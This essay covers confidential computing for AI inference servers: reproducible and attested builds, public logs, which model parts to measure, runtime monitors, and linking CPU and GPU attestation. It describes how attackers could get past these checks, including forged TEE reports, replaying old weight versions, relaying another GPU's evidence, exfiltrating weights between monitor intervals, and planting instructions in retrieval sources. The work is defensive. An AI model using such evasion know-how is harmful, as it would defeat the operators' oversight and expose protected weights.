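With a reproducible build, the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same bytes. The developer can then build the image on two machines under separate administrators and compare the hashes. If an attacker has tampered with the image on one machine, the hashes will differ. Outsiders with access to the source can make the same check. Most users won't, but a few skilled people can rebuild the software and publish the hash for everyone else.

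Few projects let outsiders reproduce their measurements. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 deployments of protected software and could reproduce the measurements of only ten, three of them with unpublished information from the developers. The resulting 91 percent failure rate includes 88 deployments that lacked source code or a reference value. Of the 27 that provided both, ten were reproduced, and that 37 percent success rate is a better guide for a developer who has all the source. Most of the sample was software for Intel's older SGX, not for confidential virtual machines.

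Many of the technical causes were familiar, such as timestamps in the output and files processed in a different order each time. Some projects had put secrets into the protected program, so nobody outside the project could reproduce it. Ten of the twelve developers interviewed said their projects did not prioritise or consider reproducibility, which suggests that motivation matters more than technique.

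A signed build record is easier to create. The build service signs a statement that a specific source version and settings produced an image with a specific hash. This works for software that does not build reproducibly, but a compromised build service can sign a false record.

An attested build service reduces that risk by running the build inside a TEE. *Kettle* (2026), a design for SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, puts a hash of the build record into the hardware's attestation report, so the chip's signature covers the record. The service's virtual machine image is reproducible, and its measurement includes the kernel command line, which the host could otherwise change unnoticed between builds. Somebody still has to reproduce this image, but only once per release of the build service instead of once for every program it builds.

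*Attestable Audit* (2026) adapts the idea to secret source code. The builder publishes the attestation report, the measurement of the finished image, and hashes of the source and build settings, while the code and image stay private. An auditor who has seen the source can confirm that its hash matches the published one, and a customer who trusts the auditor can then trace the running server back to the audited code.

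Attested builds are weak in one respect: they depend on the same hardware keys as the server. *Kettle* argues that forging a build record requires forging a report from genuine TEE hardware, and researchers have forged such reports on AMD's Milan processors. A forged build record could place a backdoored image on the list of accepted values. The developer should hold build machines to the same rules on processors and custody as the rented server. When the developer has all the source, two independent reproducible builds are the better choice for its own decision. Attested builds are more useful for convincing outsiders who may not see the code.

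### What a public log adds

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices on remote servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company publishes the measurements of all the servers' code in an append-only log, from which nobody can remove a release undetected. A phone sends the key that decrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple also promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry or when a relevant update becomes available, whichever is sooner.

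Any image that can decrypt a user's request leaves a permanent entry in a public log, so a company can't secretly sign a special image for one victim and use it to read their requests. The log discourages secret releases, but others can detect a bad image only after its release. Researchers may have only an image's hash for up to 90 days before they can examine the software. They also have to work mostly from compiled programs because Apple publishes only part of the source code.

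In 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google's servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. This is close to the developer's situation, where one company's software runs on another's machines. Apple keeps control of which software its devices accept and again promises to publish all binaries. It also maintains a second append-only record that lists the hardware in the fleet, and a provider could not add a server to such a list unnoticed.

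A public log would help the developer less in deciding whether to release weights, because the developer both writes the list of accepted images and relies on it. An internal append-only log would still expose an employee who added a hash without approval. The developer's customers, who send prompts to the server but don't write the list, would benefit from a public log in the same way as Apple's users. The developer could publish the hashes without disclosing the code.

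### Who may change the accepted values

An employee who can edit the reference values can approve a backdoored image. Spina and colleagues therefore divide the values into two tiers. The platform vendor sets the values for the kernel, operating system and monitoring software, and the tenant sets the values for its own applications but cannot override the vendor's. The verifier enforces this division with separate signing keys, separate namespaces or an equivalent mechanism, so that someone with permission to edit the tenant's values cannot use it to change the vendor's.

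The framework defends against a malicious insider at the tenant, so the arrangement makes sense for a company that trusts its platform vendor and worries about its own administrators. But it could harm the developer, because if the cloud provider counts as the platform vendor, the developer's adversary decides which kernels are acceptable.

The developer can keep the two tiers but change who controls them. The security team would set the upper tier, which covers processor firmware, GPU firmware and the kernel, starting from what AMD and NVIDIA publish. The team that runs the model would set the values for the inference software. Neither that team nor the provider could loosen the upper tier. The security team should also be able to reject a version that its supplier still accepts.

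### Twenty-four combinations and one update

Suppose the developer's lists contain two driver versions, three VBIOS versions and four guest images. If the verifier checks each list separately, and all eight GPUs have the same firmware, it accepts $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ combinations.

If each image contains its own driver, an honest server can produce only $4 \times 3 = 12$ of those combinations. In the other 12, the GPUs report firmware from a driver that the image doesn't contain. The verifier should reject these, because one way to get such a mismatch is to present evidence from GPUs in another machine. NVIDIA's compatibility matrix may exclude more combinations. For example, if the oldest VBIOS doesn't support the newer driver, and two of the images contain that driver, ten remain.

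The policy therefore needs a list of approved combinations. A CoRIM reference value describes only one component, and the draft leaves combinations to other parts of the format or to conventions in a profile. CoRIM has a tag list that activates several sets of values together or not at all, so a verifier never uses only part of an update, but the list does not make the verifier match those values as a combination.

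Suppose the developer has ten such servers and is replacing an image that has a security flaw, updating two servers a day. Each server attests every four hours and stops serving if attestation fails. The developer has to add the new image's hash before updating the first server, or that server won't get the key to the weights when it restarts. The developer also has to decide when to remove the old hash.

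| Old hash removed | Effect on service | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of day 1 | Every server still on the old image fails within four hours | The flawed image can no longer obtain the key |
| After the last server passes on day 5 | None | The provider can start the flawed image and obtain the key for five days |
| On day 35, because nobody remembered | None | The same exposure lasts 30 days longer, for no benefit |

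Removing the hash on day 1 loses 20 of 50 server-days, because two servers wait one day for their update, two wait two days, two wait three and two wait four.

The developer can largely avoid this problem by keeping one list of hashes for releasing the key and another for continuing to serve. On day 1, the developer removes the old hash from the first list but leaves it on the second. Running servers already have the weights in memory, so they can keep serving until they are updated. The provider can no longer start a new copy of the flawed image and obtain the key, although it could still exploit the flaw on a server that is already running. However, an old server that restarts during the five days has to be updated before it can load the weights again.

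For an update that only adds features, the old hash should stay on both lists until the new image is known to work, so that the developer can roll back. In either case, the developer should set the old hash's removal date when adding the new one. Certificates expire too late to retire old hashes. For example, the certificate that signs ConnectX-7 manifests is valid until the end of 2039.

NVIDIA can also force a faster rollout. If it revokes the old driver's manifest at the end of day 2, the six servers still using that driver will fail attestation as soon as the verifier receives the revocation. The developer should not override the revocation, because NVIDIA may know of an unpublished flaw. To prepare, the developer can check the compatibility matrix for manifests marked as on hold and have a tested image with a newer driver ready before NVIDIA retires the old one.

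## Deciding which parts of an AI workload must be measured

A verifier can compare reference values only with what the server has measured. On the developer's server, ordinary evidence covers the firmware of the processor and GPUs and the initial contents of the virtual machine. None of this is specific to AI. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for tracing the outputs of language-model services, notes that TEE attestation shows which measured code or environment is running, but that by default the attestation has no meaning specific to such services.

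What else must be measured depends on what the developer wants to protect. If the goal is to keep the weights secret, the evidence has to cover every program that could read the decrypted weights or send them elsewhere. If the developer or its customers also want to know that the answers come from the intended model, the evidence has to cover data as well. For example, a changed system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) can affect every answer for the worse without exposing the weights.

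The weights also have to be measured later than the code. The server can't measure the decrypted weights before it has the key, so the evidence it presents to get the key can only cover the code that will handle the weights. Evidence about the weights has to come in a second report, after they are loaded.

### Code that arrives after start-up

Many operators don't build the inference server into the virtual machine's image. They package it as a container, a bundle of a program and its libraries, which the machine downloads once it is running. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, a design for confidential workloads on the cluster manager Kubernetes, call this the image gap, because the launch measurement is complete before the container arrives. They describe three ways to close it, each of which relies on something that the launch measurement does cover:

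- The measured configuration contains a list of permitted container hashes. This gives the strongest guarantee, but every change to the list changes the launch measurement.
- The measured configuration contains the customer's public key, and the machine accepts any container signed with the matching private key. New releases then need no new reference value.
- The container is encrypted, and an attested service releases its key only to approved machines. This protects the container's contents but doesn't prove to a verifier which container is running.

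With a signing key, the evidence identifies who approved the software but not which software it is. The provider could start an old release with a known flaw, because the signature on it is still valid. The developer has one inference server and rarely changes it, so a list of hashes is the better choice. The list should cover every container in the virtual machine, because only ordinary Linux isolation separates them and a kernel flaw could let one container read another's memory.

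AI software also loads code while it runs. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes programs and libraries as the kernel loads them and records the hashes in a log. Spina and colleagues point out that IMA works best for compiled programs and files in place beforehand. It can miss scripts that a Python program fetches later or code that the program generates in memory. The developer can prevent most of this by making the file systems read-only and leaving out any means of installing packages.

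Data files can contain code as well. Python's pickle format, which some projects use for weights and adapters, can run commands when a program opens the file. A format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, avoids this.

### An inventory of what decides the output

| Part | How to bring it into the evidence | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A digest that measured code computes while loading them | Changes in memory after loading |
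| Tokenizer, which converts text to numbers and back | A hash, reported with the weights' digest | A different tokenizer loaded later |
| Adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model | A hash of each one | Adapters that the server swaps between requests |
| System prompt | A hash of its configuration file, or of the prompt used for each answer | Later messages that persuade the model to ignore it |
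| Safety filters | Hashes of their rules and code, and of their weights if they are models | Filters that run as a service on another machine |
| Inference code loaded at run time | A measured list of permitted containers, plus the IMA log | Scripts fetched later and code generated in memory |
| Retrieval sources, from which the server fetches documents for the model | A signed list of permitted databases, with hashes of fixed document collections | What a permitted database returns on a given day |
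| Tools that the model can call | The same methods as for other code if they run in the virtual machine, or a list of permitted addresses if they don't | What a remote tool does |

Before releasing the key, the developer needs evidence about the inference code and any filters or tools that run in the virtual machine, because these programs could leak the weights. The other parts mainly affect the answers, so evidence about them can wait for the second report.

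Small files matter as much as large ones. If somebody swaps the tokenizer's entries for "allow" and "deny", the model will process each word as the other, even though every weight is correct.

Prompts and filter rules are easiest to measure when they have their own files. Spina and colleagues recommend this because a verifier can't distinguish a weakened filter from a routine software update if the rules are in the server's source code, where only the container's hash covers them. Microsoft's confidential inferencing service on Azure publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*.

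*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that produces a signed record of each answer. The record covers the inputs, the system prompt, the output, and a digest of the base model and its adapter, which the system computes once at start-up and reuses. A record for each answer is useful where the prompt differs between customers, since a single hash taken at start-up couldn't show which prompt produced which answer.

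Retrieval is harder to cover. In the MITRE framework by Spina and colleagues, the operator signs a list of permitted sources, and software in the virtual machine checks outgoing connections against it. But the list doesn't fix the contents of those sources, so someone who can edit a permitted database can plant a document with instructions for the model without changing any measurement. Including a hash of each retrieved document in the record of the answer would help an investigator find the cause later, but it wouldn't prevent the attack. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* lists the provenance of external data used by AI agents among the open questions.

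### Three ways to check 140 GB of weights

Spina and colleagues consider hashing large model files at start-up too slow and propose authenticated encryption instead. Hashing the developer's 140 GB of weights would take 70 seconds at an assumed 2 GB per second, but real software can be slower. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports taking about 27 seconds to measure a 15 GB model. At that rate, 140 GB would take just over four minutes.

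Even a four-minute delay is only 0.04 percent of a week's operation, so it matters mainly to operators who start extra servers when demand rises. They can shorten it by dividing the work among eight processor cores, each of which could hash one GPU's 17.5 GB in about 9 seconds if storage can deliver 16 GB per second.

The server must hash the copy of the weights in its protected memory. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, the provider can supply the right weights the first time and different ones the second. As *Attestable Audit* describes, the measured server can then add the digest to the evidence by putting it in the hardware report's field for guest data, in the IMA log or, on Intel's TDX, in a runtime register that software can add to but not overwrite. The verifier can trust the digest because it has already checked the code that computed it.

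A hash tree lets the server check the weights in parts. The developer divides the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. With blocks of 1 MB, the 140 GB file has 140,000 blocks, and their hashes take about 4.5 MB. The root is 32 bytes and can go in the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers. The server checks each block as it reads it.

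With a hash tree, the server can reject a bad block before using it and can safely reread a block from the provider's disk later. The tree doesn't reduce the total work, because the server still has to read all the weights before it can answer anything. If the root is in the command line, the first report already commits the server to one version of the weights before the server has the key, but every new version of the model then changes the launch measurement.

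Authenticated encryption adds a short tag to the encrypted data, computed with the secret key. If someone without the key changes the data, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. The server has to decrypt the weights anyway, so this check adds almost no computation.

### Is authenticated encryption equivalent to a hash?

Authenticated encryption keeps out weights that the provider has altered or invented. But a matching tag shows only that somebody with the key encrypted the file, not which file it is, so the encryption falls short of the "equivalent integrity assurance" that Spina and colleagues say it provides.

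Suppose the developer has encrypted versions 1 and 2 of the model under the same key, and has withdrawn version 1 because it reveals private training data. The provider can keep the old encrypted file and supply it in place of version 2, and decryption will succeed.

The simplest fix is to encrypt each version with a new key, so that the key the developer releases decrypts only the intended version. Alternatively, the tag can also cover unencrypted information, such as a version label. The server must then compare the label with an expected value from the measured image or the key-release service, because the provider can supply an old file with its genuine label.

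Splitting the file creates a similar problem. AES-GCM, which the framework uses for symmetric encryption, can encrypt at most about 68.7 GB in one message, so 140 GB needs at least three. In practice the developer would use many smaller pieces so that the server can check each one before using it. Each piece's tag should cover the version, the piece's position and the total number of pieces. Otherwise the provider could reorder the pieces or combine layers from two versions encrypted under the same key.

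The developer's customers can't check a tag, because that requires the key that decrypts the weights. A tag also can't replace a hash as a public identifier, because anyone with an AES-GCM key can construct a second file with the same tag. Under the framework, operators are supposed to record "the resulting digest" as evidence, but authenticated encryption doesn't produce a digest in this sense. Another control in the framework is a signed manifest of the weights, tokenizer and configuration. The manifest would identify the version only if the server hashes what it loaded and compares the result with the manifest.

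| Method | Extra work for 140 GB | When the server notices a changed file | Does it identify the version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | 70 seconds at 2 GB per second | After the last byte | Yes |
| Hash tree | The same hashing, spread over the reading | At the first bad block | Yes, through the root |
| Authenticated encryption | Almost none beyond decryption | At the first bad piece | Only with a separate key, a checked label or a digest |

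MITRE's claim therefore holds for a developer who alone holds the key and uses a new key for each version. Anyone else needs a hash. The developer can serve both groups by hashing each piece as the server decrypts it, which adds little delay if another processor core does the hashing.

### PAL\*M: attesting what was done with a model

A digest identifies a model but not how somebody made it or what it produced. PAL\*M, from the University of Waterloo, Aalto University and KTH in Stockholm, extends attestation to operations such as training, evaluation and answering prompts. The prototype runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100:

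1. Somebody requests an operation and supplies the inputs and a challenge value.
2. Software in the virtual machine reads the inputs into protected memory and hashes them.
3. It runs the operation, with the GPU if necessary, and hashes the outputs.
4. It puts the operation's name, the challenge, the hashes and the GPU's evidence into the guest's part of the TDX report.
5. Intel's quoting enclave signs the report. Anyone can check the signed report later without contacting the server or seeing confidential data.

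Training data needed a special method, because large datasets stay on the provider's disk and training software reads their records in random order. An ordinary hash would depend on that order. PAL\*M instead uses a multiset hash:

$$\text{MSH}(M) = \prod_{b} h(b)^{M_b}$$

Here $b$ is a record joined with its position in the dataset, $M_b$ is the number of times the program read it, and $h$ turns $b$ into a number in a finite field. The product is the same in any order, but it changes if the provider alters a record or supplies it at the wrong position. Unlike a hash tree, this method reveals tampering only after the program has used the data. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest the same method for weights that a server reads from disk as needed.

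| What the attestation links | Tested on | Overhead, data in memory | Overhead, data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset and the distribution of one of its attributes | BookCorpus | 0.02% | 42.5% |
| A trained model and its data, tokenizer and settings | GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| A fine-tuned model and its base model and data | Three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| A quantized (lower-precision) model and the original | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | No dataset |
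| A model and its score on the MMLU question set | The same three models | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| One answer and its prompt, model and tokenizer | The same three models | 46–66% | Not tested |
| An answer and the whole chat session before it (50 prompts) | The same three models | 3.8–11.4% | Not tested |

These percentages are shares of the total running time, so an overhead of 66 percent means the run takes about three times as long. With Llama-3.1-8B, the time for a single attested answer rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. About 27 of the extra 29 seconds were spent on measurement, nearly all of it hashing the model again. The abstract gives a figure of under 11 percent for common operations, but the highest values in the results are slightly above that.

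A server that answers many prompts can avoid most of this overhead by hashing the model once. Asokan reports that Laminator, an earlier system that some of the same researchers developed for small models, added between 39 and 3,955 percent overhead when it attested every answer separately. The overhead fell to between 0.17 and 1.17 percent when Laminator attested a signing key once and used that key to sign each answer.

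The main alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing any of the confidential data. It needs no trusted chip, so a leaked attestation key can't undermine it. But according to Asokan, it takes about 13 minutes for one language-model inference, which is too slow for a busy service.

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked PAL\*M's protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. The proof treats the virtual machine and GPU as one trusted unit and doesn't rule out bugs in the Python scripts that take the measurements. The design also assumes that the weights fit in GPU memory. The developer's 140 GB of weights would not fit on the prototype's 94 GB card, and nobody has tested PAL\*M across eight GPUs. PAL\*M's definitions for inference have no separate entries for safety filters or retrieved documents,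 though an operator could write scripts to add them.

### Monitoring the server after loading

A hash taken at load describes the inference server at that moment. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the server, the original measurements stay the same. The MITRE framework therefore adds runtime evidence, which software in the virtual machine collects every 60 seconds by default.

To check the kernel, the monitor hashes the tables through which programs and devices call kernel functions, and compares the loaded kernel modules with a permitted list. It also watches which programs start, which network connections they open and which system calls they make. The raw data stays inside the virtual machine, which sends out only a signed verdict of pass, alert or fail. An alert leaves the machine trusted, so operators can refine their rules before enforcing them. If a machine sends no reports for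 two intervals (120 seconds by default), the framework treats it as failed.

These intervals are too long to protect weights. On a 10-gigabit connection, an attacker who breaks in just after a check could send out 75 GB before the next one. Copying all 140 GB of weights would take 112 seconds, which is shorter than the period of silence the framework allows.

Blocking unexpected connections as they are attempted is more useful here, and the framework includes a filter that does this. The developer could also limit the rate of outgoing data. At 1 MB per second, copying the weights would take about 39 hours, but ordinary text answers would still get through. An attacker who controls the virtual machine's kernel can remove both restrictions, however.

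Spina and colleagues are open about what the monitoring misses:

- Linux has debugging features that let a privileged attacker redirect kernel functions without changing the tables or the module list. Only a monitor that also lists the active hooks will find them.
- An attacker whose actions fit the expected profile raises no alarm. This includes hiding data in permitted connections or in the names that a server looks up on the internet.
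- Changing data without changing which code runs, for instance by setting a flag that grants administrator rights, also goes unnoticed.
- Evidence about behaviour on the GPU depends on measurements that vendors have not yet standardised.

The last two gaps both apply to model weights. Someone who altered the weights in GPU memory would be changing only data, on a device the monitor barely covers. The framework requires operators to disclose the limits of their kernel checks, and the developer should ask for the same disclosure about the GPUs.

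### Following execution on the processor and GPU

Control-flow attestation checks the path a program takes through its code. Before deployment, a tool maps the permitted jumps between blocks of instructions. At run time, a second tool records the blocks the program enters, and a verifier compares the record with the map. This can catch an attacker who exploits a memory bug to run parts of a genuine program in the wrong order, which a hash taken at load can't detect because the program file hasn't changed.

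Researchers have shown that such attacks also work on GPUs. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first system to attest control flow on the CPU and GPU together. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, too many to record individually. NVIDIA's GPUs run them in groups of 32, called warps, whose threads normally execute the same instruction. WarpGuard therefore writes one 16-byte record per warp. When threads within a warp take different paths, it records each group of threads separately.

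WarpGuard also records each GPU program that the processor launches, along with settings such as the number of threads. A policy specifies which programs and settings are allowed at each point in the processor's code. Without this policy check, an attacker could replace one genuine GPU program with another, and both devices' records would look normal. In the paper's example, an attacker swaps a robot's obstacle detector for a genuine but unsuitable model that usually reports no obstacle.

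In a test, WarpGuard detected a reproduced attack that redirected a GPU function to the wrong code. That code was part of the genuine program, but the jump to it wasn't on the map. The protection against swapped programs is less well tested. The prototype only lists the launches for someone to inspect, and collects the processor's records without verifying them.

WarpGuard slowed eight image-processing workloads by a factor of 15.5 to 120 when it recorded every block on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded board. Recording only the start of each function reduced the slowdown to a factor of 1.9 to 6.9. If those lower figures applied to the developer's server, which nobody has shown, it would take 16 to 56 GPUs to do the work of eight. Most of the slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. CPUs have hardware that can trace execution with an overhead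 below 5 percent, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no public equivalent.

WarpGuard trusts the operating system and drivers, and doesn't cover GPU code generated at run time, which frameworks such as PyTorch can use. A hijacked GPU program might also alter the records before the processor reads them. Even a perfect version wouldn't detect altered weights, since good and bad weights go through the same matrix multiplications. The developer shouldn't require control-flow attestation in a profile yet. Removing unnecessary software from the image and fixing known bugs quickly will reduce the same risk much more easily.

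### What complete measurements would not show

Even if the developer measured everything in the inventory and nobody tampered with any of it, customers would know which model answered them, but not whether it was safe or accurate. A model with harmful behavior would match its reference value, just as a backdoored image would.

An audit can connect the digest to test results. *Attestable Audit* describes an auditing program that runs a benchmark on the secret weights inside a TEE with a protected GPU. The program then issues a signed statement linking the weights' digest to a score, such as one for resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads). A customer who sees the same digest in the server's evidence knows the score belongs to the model in use.

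The score is still only as informative as the benchmark. If a model passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate on similar prompts is probably below about 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Those tests provide almost no evidence about a backdoor triggered by one particular phrase, because they are very unlikely to contain the phrase. Attesting the training has a similar limit. PAL\*M can show that a model came from a certain dataset, but the attestation would be just as valid if somebody had poisoned the dataset beforehand.

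Spina and colleagues place many prompt-injection and data-poisoning attacks outside what infrastructure attestation can detect. Their framework allows outside services to monitor a model's answers for changes, but doesn't yet define a format for their reports. Asad and colleagues likewise exclude application bugs and customers who query a model repeatedly to train a copy of it. The developer needs other defences against this copying, such as per-customer query limits, because the server can leak much of the model's value through its answers even when every measurement matches.

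## Combining processor and GPU evidence

To serve answers, the developer's server has to hold the decrypted weights in the virtual machine's memory, which AMD's processor protects, and in the memory of the NVIDIA GPUs, each of which protects its own. AMD's report covers only the virtual machine, and each NVIDIA report covers only one GPU. Neither company vouches for the connection between the virtual machine and the GPUs, so nine genuine reports could come from a processor and eight GPUs in different buildings.

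A GPU's attestation report is of little use without the processor's. Intel (2026) warns in its attestation service documentation that GPU-only attestation is incomplete, because the GPU relies on the processor's TEE to establish trust and manage the encrypted channel between them. Gu and colleagues add that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive data before the GPU does and has full privileges to configure the GPU. Anyone who compromises the virtual machine therefore also bypasses the GPU's protection.

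### NVIDIA's attestation sequence

Somebody first has to switch the GPU to confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset. The GPU then starts its signed firmware and blocks most of the host's access, and the driver in the virtual machine agrees on encryption keys with it. Attestation follows in seven steps:

1. *Nonce.* The verifier supplies a 32-byte nonce for the GPU.
2. *Request.* A program in the virtual machine hands the nonce to NVIDIA's driver, which passes it to the GPU.
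3. *Signed report.* The GPU returns the nonce, 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. It signs all of this with its attestation key.
4. *Certificate check.* The verifier checks the GPU's certificate chain, which NVIDIA's own verifier does before it requests the report, and then the report's signature and nonce.
5. *Reference values.* The verifier compares the measurements with NVIDIA's manifests for those versions.
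6. *Mode.* The verifier confirms that secure boot is on and debugging is off. NVIDIA's list of claims has no separate entry for confidential mode, so software in the virtual machine should also ask the driver which mode the GPU is in.
7. *Permission.* Software in the virtual machine sets the GPU to a ready state, and programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform, can then run on it.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), states that CUDA programs can run only after attestation has succeeded. Gu and colleagues write that once the verifier reports success, the user chooses whether to take the last step of allowing them to run. If they are right, the rule holds only if the software in the virtual machine enforces it.

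The GPU performs only the third step itself. Most of the others can run in the virtual machine, where the processor's evidence has to cover them:

| Software in the virtual machine | What it does | What a modified version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Relays the request and holds the encryption keys | Ask a GPU in another machine for the report, or leak the keys |
| Verifier, if it runs here | Checks the report | Approve a GPU that failed |
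| Program that sets the ready state | Permits use of the GPU | Enable a GPU that nobody has checked |
| CUDA libraries | Send programs and data to the GPU | Leak the weights or the keys that protect them |

The CUDA libraries are easy to overlook because they are ordinary user-level software. Gu and colleagues intercepted the libraries' calls and found that the libraries obtain their own set of encryption keys from the kernel driver. The developer should therefore include them in the measured image along with the driver. Moving the verifier to a machine outside the provider's control addresses only one row of the table.

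### A rule for accepting nine reports

Nothing in the nine reports links them unless the developer designs the link. The usual way is to derive every challenge from the same two values: the verifier's nonce $N$ and the public key $K$ that the virtual machine generated for this session. One possible construction is

$$g = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{"GPU"} \,\|\, N \,\|\, K\big)$$

$$u = \text{SHA-512}\big(\text{"CPU"} \,\|\, N \,\|\, K \,\|\, R_1 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, R_8\big)$$

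where $\|$ joins two values and $R_i$ is the hash of the $i$-th GPU's report. The result $g$ has 32 bytes, the length of NVIDIA's nonce, and $u$ has 64 bytes, which fills the guest's field in AMD's report. The virtual machine sends $g$ to every GPU, collects the eight reports, and only then requests the processor's report with $u$ in it.

The verifier chose $N$ and receives $K$ and the GPU reports with the evidence, so it can recompute both values. A GPU report made for a different request or key will contain the wrong $g$. Because $u$ includes hashes of the GPU reports, AMD's signature also covers the set of reports, so the provider can't replace one after the measured software has collected it.

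The verifier has to do this calculation itself. NVIDIA provides a claim that the nonce in the report matches the one given to the GPU, but this doesn't show who chose that nonce. In Intel's GPU-only option, for example, the client software generates it.

The verifier should then accept the server only if all of these hold:

- AMD's report is valid, contains $u$, and has an approved launch measurement.
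- There are exactly eight GPU reports, and each contains $g$ and passes NVIDIA's checks.
- The reports come from eight different GPUs, all on the developer's list of rented devices.
- The guest image, driver and GPU firmware form an approved combination.

The third condition is necessary because one genuine GPU can sign eight valid reports over the same nonce. The other seven GPUs, which together hold 122.5 GB of the weights, could be in any state. Giving each GPU its own nonce would not help, since the same GPU could answer all eight. Approved guest software should never collect evidence this way, but a bug could make it do so, and comparing eight identifiers takes almost no time.

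Intel's sample policies for multi-GPU servers omit this condition. Each requires a successful overall result, and most also loop over every GPU in the token, but none counts the GPUs or compares their identifiers. A token with one healthy GPU would therefore satisfy a loop meant to check eight. The labels in the token, such as "GPU-0" and "GPU-1", give only each GPU's position in the list. Intel presents most of these policies as fragments to build on, so the developer has to add the count and the comparison.

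### What the encrypted session adds

A GPU will sign any nonce it receives, whether the nonce comes from the server being attested or is relayed over a network. In TEE.fail, researchers used this to present another computer's GPU evidence as their own. A matching $g$ therefore shows that a GPU signed the report for this request, but not that the GPU is attached to this machine.

The encrypted session between the driver and the GPU narrows the gap. When the driver starts, it opens a session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The two sides agree on a secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which works even over a connection that others can read. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from that secret for different directions, purposes and parts of the GPU. They encrypt messages with AES-GCM and use a message counter,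 so the host can't read the data, and the receiver can detect altered or replayed messages.

A provider could connect the virtual machine to a fake device that relays the attestation messages to a genuine GPU elsewhere. The fake device never obtains the session keys, so it receives the weights only as ciphertext. The genuine GPU can decrypt the weights, but it protects them in its own memory. Secrecy therefore depends more on which GPU holds the keys than on where that GPU is.

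This argument assumes that the driver shares keys with the GPU whose certificate and report it forwards. The driver has to verify this, because Diffie–Hellman alone doesn't identify the other side, and an attacker in the middle could agree on one secret with the driver and another with the GPU. Gu and colleagues describe a signed report that contains measurements and version information but no session fingerprint that a remote verifier could check. The verifier therefore relies on the measured driver to make the check. NVIDIA publishes the kernel driver's source code, so the developer can have someone review how it does this.

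With a newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), the processor would help check the connection. Trusted components on the processor's side authenticate the device and control its access to the virtual machine's private memory, while the hardware encrypts the link. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) explains that a device can supply a TDISP interface report only once its configuration is locked against untrusted changes. Such a report would be much closer to evidence that the device is attached than a shared nonce is.

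TDISP needs support in a server's processor, GPU and software, and that support is still incomplete. Linux first supported the link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590 still limited both Hopper and Blackwell, its two recent GPU generations, to the older method, in which software encrypts the data and leaves it in shared memory for the GPU to read.

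### Weaknesses that a passing report does not reveal

Gu and colleagues also tested how well NVIDIA protects data on its way between the virtual machine and the GPU. They passed one H100 to a virtual machine on an AMD server with SEV-SNP and examined six data paths. Most bulk transfers were encrypted, but they found several weaknesses in the surrounding signals:

- The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves the queue's bookkeeping readable. The host can watch when commands run, and by changing the position counters it might reorder, repeat or drop some of them.
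- When the driver erases GPU memory, it signs the commands, so the host can't change them. The signal that the work is finished has no protection, and the host could alter it.
- Larger memory transfers take measurably longer, which can reveal their approximate size.

The researchers couldn't fully inspect the CUDA path, which carries the model weights, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of the CUDA libraries. They expect those libraries to encrypt the weights, but they describe this as reasoned speculation.

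They also read all 16 MB of the H100's control-register space from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, while 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do. These findings don't prove that the weights can leak, but the weaknesses are part of the approved design, so all eight GPUs could have them and still pass attestation. The developer should assume that the provider can observe patterns of GPU activity, and should ask NVIDIA what the exposed registers are for.

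### Several GPUs, switches and network cards

NVIDIA's first software releases limited a confidential virtual machine to one GPU, and older descriptions often state this limit. Gu and colleagues could still use only one of the eight GPUs in their server. In August 2025, release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed multi-GPU use for Hopper but only single-GPU use for the B200, a Blackwell model. An NVIDIA white paper from the same month described eight-GPU operation on Blackwell, but the software for it came later.

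By late 2026, both generations support eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirmed a working system with eight B200s and driver 590. The important remaining difference concerns NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs:

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
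| GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | One, or all eight in "Protected PCIe" mode | Up to eight |
| Traffic between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the newer Rubin platform as supported too.

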